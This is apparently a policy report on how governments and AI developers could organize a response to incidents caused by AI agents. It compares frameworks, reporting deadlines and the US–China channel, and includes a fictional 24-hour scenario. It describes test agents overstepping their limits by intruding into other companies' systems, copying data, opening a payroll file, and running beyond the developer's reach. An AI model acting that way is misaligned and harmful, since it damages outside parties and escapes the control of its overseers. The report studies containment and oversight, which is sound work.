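| Zhang and colleagues | A model reaches a dangerous capability | Left to existing incident rules | Developers test and monitor, and regulators require a policy | The developer, under its published policy |
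| Japan AI Safety Institute | AI behavior beyond what society or the organization will tolerate | Left to existing frameworks | Existing security teams and executives | The organization that runs the system |
| CoSAI | The incident commander declares an incident | Each organization sets its own | Commander, engineers, legal staff, communications staff | The commander inside the company, and legal staff on outside communications |
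| Open Forum | An advanced AI system is involved in a threat to public safety or national security | None proposed | Government convenes developers, data center operators and experts | Whoever the plan authorizes in advance |
| US–China channel | Not yet defined | "Promptly" | A contact in each government | Each government separately |

Some deadlines for reporting AI incidents are already law. Zhang and colleagues list 24 hours in California if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 72 hours for safety incidents under New York's act. The EU's voluntary code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches.

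Reporting an incident on time does not stop it, however. At NIST's workshop in May, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warned against treating reporting mandates as a substitute for the capacity to respond, and against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Its members have an interest in longer deadlines, and a brief first notice with the facts known so far would meet most of the concern about analysis.

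### The US–China channel

The White House and China's State Council announced the channel in almost the same words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that they differed mainly on what to call the technology, which was "SI" in Washington's statement and "AI" in Beijing's. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "SI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The published wording also left "incident" undefined, which matters far more than the label. An investor quoted in The Straits Times wondered whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line.

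In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either country promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each country must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. He says the two governments then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably need technical staff to handle the messages.

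Earlier AI talks between the US and China, held in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw American proposals to restrict a capability as "a trap". Later that year, though, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

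Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterward that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this.

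Even a working channel between Washington and Beijing would only do a liaison officer's job, because neither side could command the other's responders. It would work better if the people at each end already knew one another. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. The Pentagon response supports them, because the Virginia fire departments that regularly worked with Arlington were the ones that joined its command as asked.

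### What favors a common framework

Shared terms would take the fewest resources of any part of a common framework. If an agent copied unpublished figures from another company's server and did no other damage, that could be a control incident under the US guidance. It probably would not be a serious incident under the EU's AI Act, which generally requires harm, or a crisis under the Australian proposal. Responders in three countries could spend the first hour working out which plan to open. A common severity scale and a few shared job titles would avoid this delay, although negotiating them could take years, as it did in California.

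The terms should also work before anyone knows that AI is involved. The Japan AI Safety Institute points out that security teams often mistake an AI incident for an ordinary cyberattack at first and find the real cause later. If the framework required proof of AI involvement, responders couldn't use it to organize the investigation needed to find that proof.

Many of the people who would respond already know the roles. Google and PagerDuty use incident commanders for ordinary outages, so their engineers get far more practice than most county officials. An operations lead from one company would know roughly what to expect from a commander at another. But engineers have much less experience working under someone from a competitor or explaining server logs to a foreign ministry.

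A response organization that grows with the incident also suits incidents involving AI agents, because the first sign of trouble may be a minor alert. The leaders of OpenAI's response on July 5 did not know what their colleagues had found in June. If the June incident had stayed open, with one planning chief documenting it, the July leaders would at least have had a record to consult.

### The objections and how far they go

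An AI incident has no single scene. Agents can run in one data center and do damage in 20 countries, so no agency can claim command on the grounds that the incident is in its district. The Newcastle disease outbreak had no single scene either, and the task force organized its work across 19 counties by giving teams jobs such as tracing and disinfection. Software teams also divide incident work by job, coordinating in a chat channel. But dividing work this way doesn't give anyone the legal claim to command that comes with a place. The best substitute for a scene is probably the place where the agents run, because someone there can stop them. Governments with victims at home may not want to leave command to the developer's country, though.

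Speed is a harder problem. At Laguna Beach in 1993, well-trained responders could not keep up with a fire, and AI agents can act much faster than a fire spreads. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported new federal guidance on this problem in early December. No commander can approve a response to each step an agent takes, so the first action to stop it has to be automatic or taken by one engineer who can act without asking permission.

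After that, much of the work happens at a human pace. OpenAI began stopping its tests within hours of the July 19 alert, but took months to find and report the Medicare breach. Responders can use a planning cycle to organize how they find victims, issue warnings and preserve evidence, perhaps with operational periods of six hours instead of 12.

The Japan AI Safety Institute also foresees an AI that would judge how far an incident reaches and how to limit the damage. That would be fast, but responders might depend on the same kind of system that caused the incident. And if agents were running somewhere their developer could not reach, nobody could count on stopping them quickly. Responders would be in much the same position as the crews at Laguna Beach, and good organization would not help them much.

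The developer also knows more about its agents than anyone else and can shut them down. Oil-spill law offers the best model for this, in which the company joins the unified command, a public official has the final say, and independent experts check the company's figures. A developer may be easier to deal with than BP was, because it can usually stop its agents quickly and gains nothing from letting them continue, but it may be more tempted to understate what they did. Ortega's agency would help by having access to the model and its documents, but outside experts could do little in the first hours unless someone had arranged their access beforehand. Without a new law, the official would also have no clear power to overrule the company.

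Rival companies will not want to show one another how their models work, and governments will protect their intelligence sources. But responders cleaning up after an intrusion mainly need the times, the addresses involved, the accounts the agents used, and confirmation that the activity has stopped. Companies could agree in advance to share that list and nothing else. About ten companies joined the federal group that dealt with the Exchange attack in 2021, so they are willing to share some information.

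Hostile governments would also have to decide whether to believe each other. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, finds it unclear how Washington or Beijing would show that an intrusion by its agents was not a deliberate attack. An attacker would also call it an accident. The government whose agents intruded could make a promise the other side can check, for example that all activity from certain addresses will end by a set time. That would be better evidence of good faith than an assurance, though a government that had planned the attack could keep the same promise.

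No law establishes who commands an AI emergency, and ICS has never had a rule for choosing the commander. The officials in Oklahoma City soon settled the question themselves, but three of the four already knew one another, and the attorney general could order FEMA to step back. Nobody can give such an order to two governments and a private company. The governments and the company could at least agree beforehand whose work comes first. For example, responders might stop the AI agents, then restore services that people's lives depend on, and only then give priority to evidence.

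There may also be too few real emergencies to practice on. Small incidents are common enough, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organizations, and a developer's staff can practice the roles in each one. They can also rehearse old cases, which takes little effort and can expose flaws in the rules. Gomez and colleagues walked through ten incidents on paper and found that some reporting rules depended on information the developer would not have. But rehearsals did not save the response in Manchester, and they would be of limited use here unless they included outsiders, such as a hospital that has never heard of the developer.

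On balance, the objections are stronger against a shared command than against a shared way of organizing. AI developers are in a reasonably good position on trained staff and regular practice, but a bad one on trust between organizations and agreement about who is in charge. Those last two factors explain much of why the response at the Pentagon went better than the one at the Superdome.

### A hypothetical case: the first 24 hours

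This case is fictional. At 8 p.m. on a Tuesday in December, a developer in California finds that agents in one of its tests are active on the systems of two other companies: a payroll company in Ohio, where it is 11 p.m., and a freight company in Melbourne, where it is 3 p.m. on Wednesday. The companies and both governments have already agreed to use ICS roles in such an event, but nobody has passed a new law.

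| Role | Who fills it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | The developer's on-call engineer, then its head of security | Can direct only the developer's staff |
| Unified command, from the fifth hour | The head of security, a security chief from each victim, an official from CISA and one from Australia's Department of Home Affairs | Each member controls only its own people and systems, and none has the final say |
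| Safety officer | A senior engineer who did not work on the test | Can stop anything on the developer's machines but nothing elsewhere |
| Information officer | The developer's head of communications | Cannot keep a victim or a minister from speaking first |
| Liaison officer | A developer employee with the contact list | Depends on someone answering |
| Operations chief | The developer's lead security engineer | Can advise the victims' technicians but not order them |
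| Planning chief | An engineer who keeps the record and writes the plans | Sees only the logs that companies hand over |
| Logistics chief | A manager who finds relief staff, secure lines and computing power | Cannot requisition another company's experts |
| Finance/administration chief | An accountant who works with the lawyers | Has no agreement on who pays |

The unified command is large for an incident with two victims, but the victims need seats because only they control their own systems.

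| Hours | What happens | Where authority or information runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The on-call engineer takes command. An automatic rule stops the test, and the safety officer stops all similar runs. | The developer does not know whether any agents are running elsewhere. |
| 1–2 | The planning chief matches the outside addresses to the two companies. The liaison officer reaches Melbourne but gets a recorded message in Ohio. | Nobody has a night number for the payroll company. |
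| 2–3 | The head of security takes over command after a briefing. The freight company copies its evidence and disconnects its booking system. | Only the freight company can decide to disconnect. |
| 3–4 | The liaison officer calls CISA and the Australian government. | No rule says which government leads. California's 24-hour deadline does not apply, because nobody's life is at risk. |
| 4–6 | The unified command holds its first call and agrees on objectives: confirm that every agent has stopped, find all the victims, protect essential services and save the evidence. | The payroll company is still missing, so nobody can speak for it. |
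| 6–8 | The payroll company's security chief reads her messages at 6 a.m. and joins. She finds that the agents opened a file of wages due at 9 a.m. | She cannot tell whether they changed it. |
| 8–10 | The FBI wants the payroll server left alone. The company wants to restore it and pay people. | The unified command cannot overrule either. The company decides to copy the evidence first and pay the wages four hours late. |
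| 10–12 | Logs show that the agents also used an account at a rival AI developer. | The rival confirms that the account exists, but its lawyers will not release the records. CISA can only ask. |
| 12–13 | The day shift arrives in California. A new commander for the developer's staff accepts the handover aloud, and the second plan takes effect. | It is 3 a.m. in Melbourne, and the freight company has nobody to relieve its tired staff. |
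| 13–15 | Australian officials ask for complete transcripts of the agents' actions. | The developer sends a timeline, but its lawyers want to review the transcripts. Australia has no quick way to compel a company in California. |
| 15–16 | A Melbourne newspaper calls. An Australian minister makes a statement before the joint one is ready. | The information officer has no authority over the minister. |
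| 16–18 | The log search shows that agents first reached the freight company nine days earlier. | The company keeps logs for seven days, so nobody can recover the first two. |
| 18–20 | A research manager asks to restart other agent tests. The safety officer refuses, and senior leaders agree. | If the leaders had overruled the safety officer, neither government would have had a clear power to stop the restart. |
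| 20–22 | CISA suggests that independent engineers check whether every agent has stopped. | The engineers have no agreement that gives them access, so the unified command has only the developer's word. |
| 22–24 | The unified command approves a plan for the second day, with more searches and a cautious restart of the booking system. | Nobody has agreed who will pay or who can declare the incident over. |

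In the first hour of this case, the developer stops the agents it knows about, and most of the remaining work is finding out what they did. The Incident Command System gives the responders one list of objectives, a record that carries over between shifts and a contact in each organization, but they still lack the rival's records, the lost logs and an independent check on the developer.

The structure would also be harder to run if the log search found many more victims. A unified command with a seat for each of 100 companies would be too large to hold a useful meeting. At a span of control of five, keeping in touch with the companies would take 20 coordinators, four supervisors and one person at the top, or 25 people in all. A national agency in each country could represent the companies there, but it would still need their permission to access their systems.

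If the freight company were in Shanghai, there would probably be no unified command. The developer in California would tell the US government, which would have to decide whether to use the channel to Beijing, and Chinese officials would then have to decide whether to believe the message. They might already have noticed the intrusion and started treating it as an attack. The developer would call the freight company's technicians directly only if neither government prevented it.

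### What could start within months, and what needs law or treaty

Developers could make several of the necessary changes on their own within months. They could adopt the same role names, give a safety officer written authority to stop any test, and let the commander send a first warning without waiting for lawyers to approve it. Each could publish a phone number that someone answers day and night. They could also agree with governments on a severity scale, a one-page first notice, and a short list of facts that every victim should receive. A joint exercise with a few likely victims and at least one foreign government would quickly show which parts did not work.

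FIRESCOPE began on the same voluntary basis, and its members kept full authority over their own territory. That arrangement should suit AI developers too, since they can use a common structure without giving competitors power over their models. Contracts could go a little further by giving independent engineers the right to inspect a developer's systems after an incident, or by committing two rivals to exchange account records. But contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and careless developers may be the least likely to sign.

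Governments need legislation to assign the final say, to require that victims be warned by a fixed deadline, and to create a power to demand records from a company that refuses to share them. The law would also have to define which events trigger these powers, preferably before anyone has suffered harm, and who pays for the response. Australia would have more to do, because its law on critical infrastructure does not treat advanced AI computing as a distinct source of risk, according to Open Forum. Grundy and Sadler want the government to make sure that the law covers the companies that provide this computing.

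One country's law has limited force in another. Friendly governments could handle many cases with a written agreement that the country where the agents run leads the shutdown and each country leads the recovery at home. They would probably need a treaty to give a foreign official binding authority over a developer, or to give inspectors the right to check that its agents had stopped.

The United States and China are unlikely to go that far. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The two governments could still define an incident, name the people at each end of the channel and test it regularly.
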